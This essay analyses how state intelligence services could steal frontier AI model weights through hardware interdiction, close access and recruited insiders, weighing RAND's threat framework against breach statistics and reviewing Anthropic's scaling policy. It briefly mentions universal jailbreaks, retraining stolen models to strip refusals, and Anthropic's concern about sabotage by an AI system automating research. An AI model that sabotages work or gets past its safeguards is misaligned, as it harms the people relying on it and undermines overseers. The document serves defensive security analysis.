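# Hardware interdiction, close-access operations and human sources: state capabilities that breach data rarely records, and what they mean for AI model weights

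## The three kinds of operation and the framework used for AI weights

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence (SIGINT). *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an item in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how agency staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, installed "beacon implants" in them and put them back in transit. In one case, a beacon called back after several months and let the agency survey the network around it.

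Hardware interdiction means diverting equipment between its maker and its customer, altering it, and sending it on. An implant is hardware or software that someone secretly adds to a device to get outside access or collect data. Intelligence services have two other old ways of reaching a system that they cannot easily attack over the internet. A close-access operation puts people or equipment physically near the target, such as a team that breaks into an office Wi-Fi network from a parked car, or someone who walks into the building. A human source is a person with access whom a service recruits, pressures or places. Using such sources is called human intelligence. Breach datasets contain few cases of any of the three, so people who protect the most advanced AI models disagree about how much to spend on defending against them.

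Remote hackers can work from their own offices, while close-access operations require travel to the target. The US Department of Justice described both methods when it charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the indictment, the conspirators first researched victims and sent them tailored phishing emails. When this failed to capture a login, or captured one without the necessary privileges, "close access teams" travelled to the target's location and broke in through Wi-Fi connections, including those of hotels, with support from colleagues in Russia.

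Travel also exposes people to arrest. RAND, a US research organisation, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that people who seek physical access are more likely to be caught than online intruders, and often face heavier penalties. A capable intelligence service can reduce that risk by anonymously hiring local criminals to enter a building that is easy to get into. Its recruiters can also pose as somebody else, so that an employee who reports the approach does not expose the state behind it.

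These operations also reach fewer targets than remote attacks can. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers tampered with one software company's updates, opened backdoors into 18,000 organisations and then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, recounted in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. An interdiction team has to handle each shipment, a close-access team can be in only one city at a time, and a human source usually has access to only one employer. States therefore have a reason to save these methods for targets that matter a great deal to them and resist remote attack.

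### Why a copy of the weights is worth the trouble

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Few organisations have the computing power, data and expertise to produce them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from the weights.

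Most of a developer's safeguards stop working once someone steals the weights file. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, because the thief runs it on separate machines. Further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of such a theft as "immediate, deployable capability", in contrast to a stolen research idea, which the thief must still build into something.

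The loss is also permanent, because a company cannot recall a stolen file the way it can change a stolen password. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, and both stayed public. Neither leak is much evidence about theft by states. Nevo points out that Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and that Mistral had shared its model freely with customers, one of whose employees posted it. When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation arrives, Nevo said it depends on the purpose. In a race between countries, a copy becomes outdated, though it might still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't reduce the danger. All this applies only to weights that the developer keeps private, since RAND sees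 no point in securing particular copies of published weights.

Copies of the weights can sit in many places. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the company's own use of the model, public access over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organisation runs the model itself. Much of this happens in data centres, often a cloud provider's. Staff devices may also hold weights unless the company confines the weights to servers, and even then an attacker can use the logins stored on laptops. RAND also warns of backups, leftover training checkpoints and temporary copies that researchers forgot to delete. Attackers may also go through suppliers, from the firms that make the servers to vendors with access to company data.

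Model weights are somewhat easier to defend because they are so large. The weights of a leading model ran to terabytes in 2024, so nobody can memorise them the way an engineer can memorise an architecture. Interdiction, close access and recruitment will therefore often supply a step towards the theft, such as a password or access to an internal network. RAND reports, for example, that many experts think attacks that read a computer's electrical or acoustic emissions are too slow to extract the weights, but that these attacks can capture the key that decrypts them.

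### Sources, insiders and incident data

An insider is anyone who misuses legitimate access, whether or not a state is involved. A human source inside a company is an insider, but an engineer who copies files out of resentment or for a cause may be acting alone. The access logs may look the same in either case. An intelligence service adds money, threats (sometimes against relatives), a cover story and someone who knows what to ask for. RAND stresses that the employee may never learn who is asking. For example, a service might approach someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast by posing as people who want to slow it down. A service can also train candidates before they apply for a job, and because many employers screen for similar qualities, it can use the same people against several companies. The distinction between a source and a lone insider is less clear when a service finds an employee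 with a grievance and encourages it.

The distinction between lone and recruited insiders hardly matters when estimating how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read the weights. Nevo doubts that the head of any leading AI company has 50 employees whom they trust, with at least 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. If 50 employees could read the file, and each independently had a 98% chance of not leaking it, the chance that nobody leaked it would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. The 98% is an illustration that nobody has measured, but the calculation explains why security people care so much about how many employees can read the file.

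Claims about how often any of this happens usually rest on data on recorded security incidents. One widely used source is the US telecoms company Verizon. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and cyber insurance brokers. Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. More than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches.

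Verizon sorts what attackers did into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. These can cover a break-in or a corrupt employee, but a case is recorded only if someone notices it and it reaches a contributor, so an implant that nobody finds is left out. Recording probability is the chance that an operation that took place ends up in a given dataset.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

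RAND based its framework on published cases and on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It starts with a list of 38 attack vectors, which are ways of stealing weights or getting closer to them. These fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
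- attacks specific to AI
- non-trivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

RAND could list an attack vector for any of three reasons: it found evidence of a successful real attack, most of the experts who commented judged the method new but likely, or several experts testified that real cases existed without public evidence. RAND relied on the third reason for a small number of advanced methods that some states use, so readers cannot check those entries against the public record.

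Hardware interdiction has no entry of its own but belongs under supply chain attacks, in the vector that covers equipment the organisation uses. It also overlaps with an AI-specific vector that includes tampering with the processors on which models run. Close-access operations fall mostly under unauthorised physical access, though some, such as planting microphones or tapping cables, fall under non-trivial access to data or networks. Human sources fall under human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placing of candidates, along with pressure on the organisation itself. These four categories contain 18 of the 38 vectors, but that proportion does not measure their share of the danger, because RAND drew the categories mainly for readability and the 18 include things as different as a poisoned software package and a military takeover of a data centre.

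RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation, and each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these attacker definitions in 2026.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
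| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely to stop them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most |
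| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

RAND grouped the lone insider with the criminal gangs in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. The insider has far less money and skill than the gangs but much better access. An employee working for a major intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, even if that employee has the same permissions as a lone insider.

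RAND includes human intelligence and physical operations in its definitions of OC4 and OC5. The teams it describes, of 100 and 1,000 people respectively, include specialists in both and have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. A company therefore cannot reach SL4 by hardening its network alone. RAND says explicitly that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Someone who believes that states will stick to remote hacking can still dispute RAND's picture of the attacker, but should do so before anyone budgets for physical security.

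The definitions list what an operation can draw on, but not what it will use. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but the definition does not specify how many of those would involve sending someone to a building or approaching an employee.

RAND's method of assigning defences to levels has the same gap. Experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for feasibility, separately for each attacker class, and a defence against that vector first appears at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1. The score reflects whether an attacker could carry out the attack and would be willing to, given the cost and risk, but not how many such attacks take place. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company has to address them if it plans against states, but not if it plans only against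 criminals and its own staff. The experts disagreed more about feasibility for OC4 and OC5 than for the other classes.

The upper security levels are expensive. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for that level, with constraints such as limited connectivity and fixed software. A security chief deciding how much to spend on these defenses can consult thousands of recorded breaches that began with phishing or unpatched software, but very few that began with an intercepted server or a recruited engineer.

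## The case for following the incident record

There is a good case for dealing with phishing and unpatched software first. Common attacks are well documented, most organisations have not finished defending against them, and intelligence services use many of the same openings as criminals. Money spent on inspecting server shipments guards against something the company may never encounter. The writers this argument draws on were not discussing model weights, and their advice is about what to do first, so none of them denies that states intercept hardware or recruit staff.

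### How recorded breaches begin

Verizon's 2026 report examines the first step in about 20,000 of the breaches it covers. In 31% of them, the attacker began by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing came next at 16%, then credential abuse, mostly the use of stolen logins, at 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker talks to the victim, often by phone, and makes up a story to get help. Credential abuse fell from 22% the year before, partly because Verizon began to count pretexting separately. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%. Attackers also use stolen logins later in an attack, and credential abuse appeared at some stage in 39% of breaches.

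These percentages exclude breaches that began with an error or with someone misusing their own access. They leave out theft by a bribed engineer who copies files with valid permissions, so the 31% is not a basis for comparing software flaws with recruited employees.

State-affiliated attackers appeared in close to 15%, or nearly 2,500, of the 16,491 breaches for which Verizon could identify the type of outsider involved, so the record covers more than ordinary crime. But the figures for how breaches begin pool all attackers, and organised criminals far outnumber states, so the 31% figure for software flaws is not an estimate of how often state hackers rely on them.

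The record also shows that much basic work remains. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Of the catalogued flaws that attackers tried to exploit almost every day, 80% were already in the public register of vulnerabilities before 2024.

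AI has so far mostly helped attackers do familiar things faster. Verizon and the AI company Anthropic studied 793 users whom Anthropic had penalised for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The median technique these users sought help with was already used by 55 known pieces of malware or hacking tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed had at most one known example. The study covers only users Anthropic caught, and Verizon warns that the finding may soon be out of date.

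### Adjusting the baseline

In an appendix to the Verizon report, the cyber risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains how to use such figures to make decisions. He first warns against reading them as probabilities. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for money, appeared in 48% of breaches, but that figure covers only recorded breaches, so it doesn't measure an organisation's chance of suffering an attack.

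Martin-Vegue advises readers to find the figures for organisations of their own industry, size and region, then adjust them up or down. The strongest evidence for an adjustment is the organisation's own history, followed by what hired testers find when they attack it. The organisation should also compare its defences with those that failed elsewhere and assess how well it detects intrusions. Peers' reports and insurers' questions are supporting evidence.

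In the worked example, a hospital finds that phishing is common in healthcare breaches. Attackers have successfully phished it twice in eighteen months, 28% of its staff click on simulated phishing emails, and its remote-access system lacks a second login check. The hospital concludes that it is more exposed than the baseline, adds the check and runs monthly simulations. Six months later, the click rate is 8%.

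An AI developer could follow the same procedure and end up spending more on physical security. If hired testers walked into its offices and reached a server room, that would justify better locks and guards, even if Verizon had never recorded such a case. The procedure works less well for hidden implants, because a company that has never had a way to detect them can't conclude much from having found none.

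### What an NSA hacking chief recommended

In January 2016, Rob Joyce, who led Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, told a security conference in San Francisco which practices most frustrate intruders (Joyce, 2016, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*). According to Ferran (2016), in *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*, Joyce said that on large corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix because the software's maker doesn't yet know of them. He said other routes were "easier, less risky, and quite often more productive". Government Technology's *NSA’s ‘Hacker in Chief’ Offers Cyberprotection Advice* reported two methods he thought government hackers were more likely to use than zero-days: tailored phishing emails, and SQL injection, which tricks a website into giving up the contents of its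 database.

The failings Joyce described were mundane. The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) lists administrator passwords left inside scripts, networks with no internal barriers, and warnings in the logs that nobody followed up. Joyce also said that NSA staff sometimes tested a network, reported its weaknesses, and found the same problems two years later. His remedies included prompt patching, tight permissions, and close attention to any user whose behavior suddenly changes.

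Few people with direct knowledge of state hacking have spoken this openly, and the talk fills part of the gap in Verizon's figures. Some listeners doubted Joyce's motives. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in eWeek, thought the advice was good but suspected that the NSA considered itself too sophisticated for the advice to make much difference.

A bigger limitation is that Joyce was comparing known flaws with zero-days, and he compared neither with an intercepted server or a recruited employee. His account included some physical reconnaissance, and the use of infected removable media to reach networks with no outside connection. The NSA was also intercepting shipments by 2010. Joyce conceded that "well-run networks" make the NSA's job hard. That supports good upkeep, but it also means that his advice is most useful to a company with poor upkeep. A company that has already followed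 it needs to know what a determined service would try next, which he did not discuss.

### Herley's argument about necessary defences

Even a well-run company faces a long list of further security measures that someone considers essential. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that evidence can lengthen this list but never shorten it. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but if none occurs, the system may be secure or the attack may not have come yet.

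To say that a measure such as inspecting every new server is necessary is to claim that every system that will avoid bad outcomes uses it. A single system that was secure without inspections would refute the claim. But nobody can ever identify such a system, because whether it will avoid bad outcomes depends on a future with no end date. Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the advice to use longer passwords, since someone could still guess his password tomorrow.

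The weaker claim that a measure "improves" security has the same problem. Suppose that people who use the measure suffer just as many attacks as people who don't. Its supporters can reply that it is a second line of defence, which matters only when the first fails, that attackers happened to find an easier route, or that the attack is too rare for the difference to show. Each reply may be true. But unless supporters specify what result would count against the measure, they can explain away any result.

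Security measures therefore accumulate, because a newly discovered or even imagined attack can justify another defence, while "no possible observation argues one out". There is also no good way to rank the measures, because each rests on its own untested assumptions. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own strong password. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. The rule makes sense for any one account, but nobody could follow it for all 100 from memory.

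Logically, this does not count against defences for hardware, buildings and staff in particular, because the proof works for any X, including patching. "You must patch to be secure" is as impossible to refute as "you must inspect your servers", so the proof alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Herley exempts claims that a measure produces better observed outcomes, because a study that found no effect would contradict them. Researchers can test patching this way because thousands of breaches begin with software flaws, but the theft of model weights from leading developers offers far fewer cases. Suppose that five developers each faced a 5% yearly chance of losing their weights to a recruited employee, and that five others had a vetting programme that halved the risk. After 20 years, the expected number of thefts would be 5 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Chance could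 easily produce or hide a gap of that size, even if the developers discovered every theft. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would have the same problem. This makes vetting hard to test, but it isn't evidence that vetting doesn't work.

Two other points in Herley's paper apply more strongly to these three threats. Security specialists often assume that attackers will do everything they can do. A common justification is that many computer exploits, unlike crimes in the physical world, cost the attacker almost nothing. That justification does not cover interdiction, break-ins or recruitment. Herley also argues that waste matters most when a measure takes ongoing resources, particularly human effort. Vetting employees and escorting visitors both take ongoing human effort.

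Supporters of these defences can answer much of the objection by making narrower claims. For example, a company can test the claim "If someone alters a server before delivery, our inspection will find the change" by altering a few of its own servers. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley recommended saying in advance what evidence would change one's mind. The 2016 paper warns that conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" are too loosely defined for this. RAND's attacker classes are more definite, but few companies could hire 100 specialists for a year to test themselves against an OC4 operation. A successful test would also show only that a defence works if the attack comes, not whether it will come.

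### The disputed Super Micro chips

People who prefer to follow the record can also point to a report of hardware spying that nobody has publicly confirmed. On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on the motherboards of servers sold by Super Micro, a Californian company. According to the summary in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018), the chips were allegedly added during manufacturing in China, disguised as another component, and let spies contact the servers remotely and take control of them. Security testers reportedly found them in 2015 while examining Elemental, a video-compression firm that Amazon was about to buy, and Apple insiders said their company had found some too. Bloomberg cited 17 people, including six current and former national security officials. Krebs (2018)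 put the number of affected companies at almost 30, and noted a day after publication that nobody had corroborated the story.

This would be tampering at the factory rather than interdiction in transit, but either way a customer would have to decide whether to trust new equipment.

The companies named in Bloomberg's Super Micro story denied it in unusually firm terms. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* stated that Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Super Micro boards in its systems, and had not taken part in a government investigation. Apple denied the claims in a letter to Congress. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, and Fortune (2018) carried its statement that all 17 sources had confirmed the manipulation of hardware or other elements of the attacks. Super Micro then hired an outside firm, which found "absolutely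 no evidence of malicious hardware" on its boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro*. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also rejected the story, which matters because the companies had an interest in reassuring their customers.

In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) gave two reasons for not believing the story. If someone had put malicious chips on circuit boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. There were also easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor into networking equipment.

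On 12 February 2021, Bloomberg published a longer history of the alleged tampering. According to DCD, a data centre trade publication, the article claimed that the US Department of Defense had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010 because of hidden chips. It also described an FBI investigation, begun in 2012, that monitored a small group of Supermicro employees. A security executive told Bloomberg that the US Air Force had briefed him about a chip built into the design of a device. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations", denied that any government agency had ever contacted it about such investigations, and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident had occurred.

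Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, accepted that some espionage may have taken place but objected that Bloomberg's second article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. He also asked why none of the alleged chips had appeared in public in more than two years. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, seems to have found the sequel more persuasive, and one commenter on his post assured him that he had not been wrong the first time. Bloomberg had not retracted either article.

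Super Micro's share price plunged after the story but soon recovered. DCD reports that the company also moved manufacturing out of China because the reporting had worried its customers. If the allegations were false, Super Micro paid for an unnecessary move. An AI developer that replaced its servers after every such report could waste a lot of money in the same way.

The 2018 article described chips at almost 30 companies, so many people should have been able to produce one. Nobody has, which counts heavily against the article. A single altered server sent to one customer would leave much less evidence, and Krebs pointed out that supply-chain threats are generally hard to detect and verify. The missing photograph is therefore a reason to doubt the article, but a much weaker reason to doubt that states tamper with individual shipments, a practice the NSA's own newsletter confirms.

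### Rare losses that a company cannot recover from

The incident record mostly shows how attacks happen, but a security budget also depends on how much damage they do. Suppose a company faces a 20% yearly chance of an ordinary breach costing $2 million, and a 0.2% chance of a theft causing $200 million in harm. Each has an expected loss of $400,000 a year, although the breach is a hundred times as likely. Verizon notes that a malicious insider can do at least as much damage as an outsider, even though insiders appear in only 12% of breaches and many of those cases are mistakes.

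Herley similarly concedes that, although doing everything is neither possible nor appropriate for most internet users, neglecting any defence might be an unacceptable risk for "very high value targets". The weights of a leading AI model plausibly qualify, so a developer cannot dismiss a defence just because the attack it guards against is rare. Not every proposed defence is worth buying, though, since even a rich company has a limited budget and Herley's complaint about unranked lists still applies.

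Martin-Vegue's strongest form of evidence, an organization's own incident history, is also harder to use for weight theft. The hospital learned from being phished twice because it could recover and try again. A developer cannot retrieve stolen weights, so the first incident it records could be the loss it most wanted to prevent. It has to estimate the chance of such a theft before it has a record. Verizon's data can inform an estimate like the 20% for ordinary breaches, but the 0.2% needs another source.

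## The case for planning from what states can do, and who should do it

A developer with no history of weight theft can base its plans on what intelligence services are able to do. RAND took this approach in 2024 and concluded that the public record understates the danger. Others rate the same services just as highly but argue that a company cannot stop a determined state, so it should spend its security budget on protection against less capable attackers and leave defense against states to government.

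### Why the public record may understate the threat

RAND argues that outsiders know about only some of the attacks that take place, and that they miss a larger share of the most advanced ones, since skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who counts only detected operations will underestimate how feasible the advanced methods are and how often states use them.

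RAND also gives reasons why a careful outsider would underestimate what states can do. States have repeatedly used techniques years or decades before anyone else discovered them, so a list of 38 attack vectors is probably incomplete. Outsiders also tend to estimate the cost of an attack as if the attacker were starting from nothing. In RAND's example, buying or developing a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence service that already employs recruiters and people who know how to alter a server.

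The Washington Post reported in 2013 that US spy agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, some of them physical. The count of 231 gives a sense of scale, but it became public two years late, covers only one country, and doesn't separate remote break-ins from operations that needed someone near the target.

Some steps of the argument are better supported than others. RAND cites a 2017 study of zero-days to support the claim that skilled intruders stay hidden for years. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that study found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider disclosing it. This measures how long flaws stay secret, and an intruder who uses one may be caught much sooner for some other reason.

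The testimony about unpublished attacks is better evidence because it comes from people who know of cases the public cannot see. But only six of RAND's 32 interviewees were national security officials, and RAND does not report how many attacks they had in mind, over what period, or by what methods, so readers cannot check their claims.

The missing information about methods is the biggest problem. If nine out of ten top-tier state attacks never became public, the true total would be ten times the known one. But if nearly all the hidden attacks were remote break-ins, a company would have learned little about intercepted servers or recruited engineers. The officials' statement supports a warning about hardware, buildings and staff only if such operations stay hidden at least as often as remote ones. That is plausible, but the interviews don't establish it. RAND also accepts that even the most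 advanced states run top-priority operations infrequently.

### How RAND's experts judged feasibility

RAND's feasibility scores are the other support for planning from capability. Besides the six officials, RAND interviewed eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies, six prominent security industry experts, four independent AI experts and two insider threat specialists. A score roughly represents how likely a single operation is to succeed. Partial progress counts as success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but control of a random company device with no useful permissions does not count.

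RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 security, the lowest of its five levels. If a method was designed to beat a particular defence, they had to assume the victim had that defence. A leading AI developer is presumably better protected than the average company, so some scores may be too high for it. But each score covers only one attempt. If a method works one time in five and attempts are independent, a state that tries five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of succeeding at least once.

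The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. Because so few interviewees specialized in insider threats, some of the human intelligence scores may rest on a handful of informed opinions.

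RAND disregarded any proposed score that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times. This rule is sensible but will tend to push scores up, because a documented attack can show that attackers have a capability, but it is hard to imagine a document showing that they lack one. Herley complained of a similar asymmetry in claims about necessary defences.

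The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing logins. Their answers varied widely on the most capable states, and on physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, human intelligence and unusual routes to data, such as reading a computer's emissions. They disagreed even more about how often attackers use each method and which attackers use it. The main exception was that they generally agreed insiders were a significant source of risk.

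A score of 4 for hardware tampering is therefore much less reliable than a 4 for phishing. But the disagreement counts against the suspicion that security professionals all exaggerate exotic threats, since their answers should then have been more alike.

Readers can check part of this work, because RAND published the combined scores and attached real examples to most of the attack vectors. The examples are decent evidence that states can carry out these attacks, but neither the examples nor the scores show how often they do.

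### What the 2026 study adds

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Ten experts met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed in writing or at other times. The researchers also held eight individual interviews. Three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, three in hardware security and one in supply chain attacks. Their RAND report, published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them carried over from the work on weights.

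The participants consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern and rated it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. They thought amateurs and lone professionals would find it much harder to tamper with hardware in the supply chain, because this takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting presence.

If amateurs can do it, much of the concern is about employees who say too much at a conference or over dinner, not only about spies. A researcher may give away a valuable insight in a few sentences without noticing, but nobody can give away terabytes of weights that way. The six vectors that the study added include conversations that draw out secrets, former employees who remember them, and glances over someone's shoulder at a screen. Any of these might help someone plan a theft of weights, but none would be enough to obtain the weights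 themselves.

The ranking of human intelligence as the top concern therefore does not apply directly to weights. Bribery, extortion and placing candidates are still relevant, because both frameworks include them and a bribed engineer can copy a file as well as describe an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably choose level 4 protection for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

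The scoring method also limits what the result means. Participants answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the pooled answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows broad agreement that an attack is possible, not that it is likely to succeed. An attack would score highly even if every participant thought it could just about work.

The study's most useful finding for a security budget may be that experts disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as rooms shielded to stop signals leaking out. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may have seen attacks that the others had not, or they may have spent their careers in buildings where such measures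 are routine and publicly funded. RAND anonymised the answers, and no public evidence settles which explanation is right.

### Mickens and the attacker nobody can stop

Some of RAND's 2024 interviewees thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others claimed that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, a company might reasonably ask why it should spend anything on trying to stop one.

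*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014) made the pessimists' case as comedy. Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. The essay still circulates, and in August 2025 the software developer Kaplan-Moss recommended it as a classic of threat modelling, the practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

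Mickens considers three attackers who might want to get into your email. He recommends strong passwords to keep out a vengeful former partner. To keep out organised criminals, he says you also need the common sense not to click on dubious advertisements. He jokes that stopping the Mossad would take magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and he expects the Mossad to win anyway. One of his scenarios is a kind of hardware attack, in which the Mossad uses a drone to replace the victim's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium. His serious complaint is that security researchers work on elaborate threats that almost nobody faces, while ordinary people still lack an easy way to create strong passwords they can remember.

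This advice is good for one person's email but poor for a company that holds model weights. A private person can do almost nothing to hinder the Mossad, but a leading AI developer can hire guards, vet its staff and redesign its data centres. The email user also bears most of the loss from a breach. If a state steals a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, so the company's willingness to accept the risk isn't enough to justify taking it.

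Mickens's division also leaves out how hard the state is trying. In RAND's account, the leading countries can each run many standard operations (OC4) a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones (OC5). A company that stops most OC4 operations can still lose to the Mossad, but a state that wants the company's weights must then use one of its few top-priority operations or find an easier target. This will help less if the best AI models become a top priority for several states.

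### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Companies that train advanced models also have to decide which attackers to plan for. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to what its models can do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

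Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which applied to its more dangerous models, covered threats from criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees and some state-sponsored programmes. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated "state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a state has recruited or pressured. That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally.

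Anthropic argued that the models did not yet warrant protection against such people, not that such people were impossible to stop. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they did not affect the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it worried most about sabotage by the AI system itself.

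This reasoning leaves out a state that wants the model for its own laboratories or armed forces and does not intend to release it. The small number of capable employees is also little comfort, because an intelligence service needs only one. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, so a sceptic may suspect that it was adjusting the standard to what it could meet, though its stated reasons may be the real ones. The exclusion did not mean that Anthropic ignored spying, since its 2024 plans for ASL-3 already included buying staff devices directly from vetted manufacturers and sweeping its premises for surveillance equipment.

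In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, lists strong protection against states only among the recommendations.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry on stolen weights and insiders |
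|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue "moonshot" security research, and keep central logs that help detect suspicious insiders | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls that hold even against insiders with the most access |

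The recommendation on insiders goes far beyond the 2025 standard, since its controls should bind even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay them if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, until its own measures match theirs.

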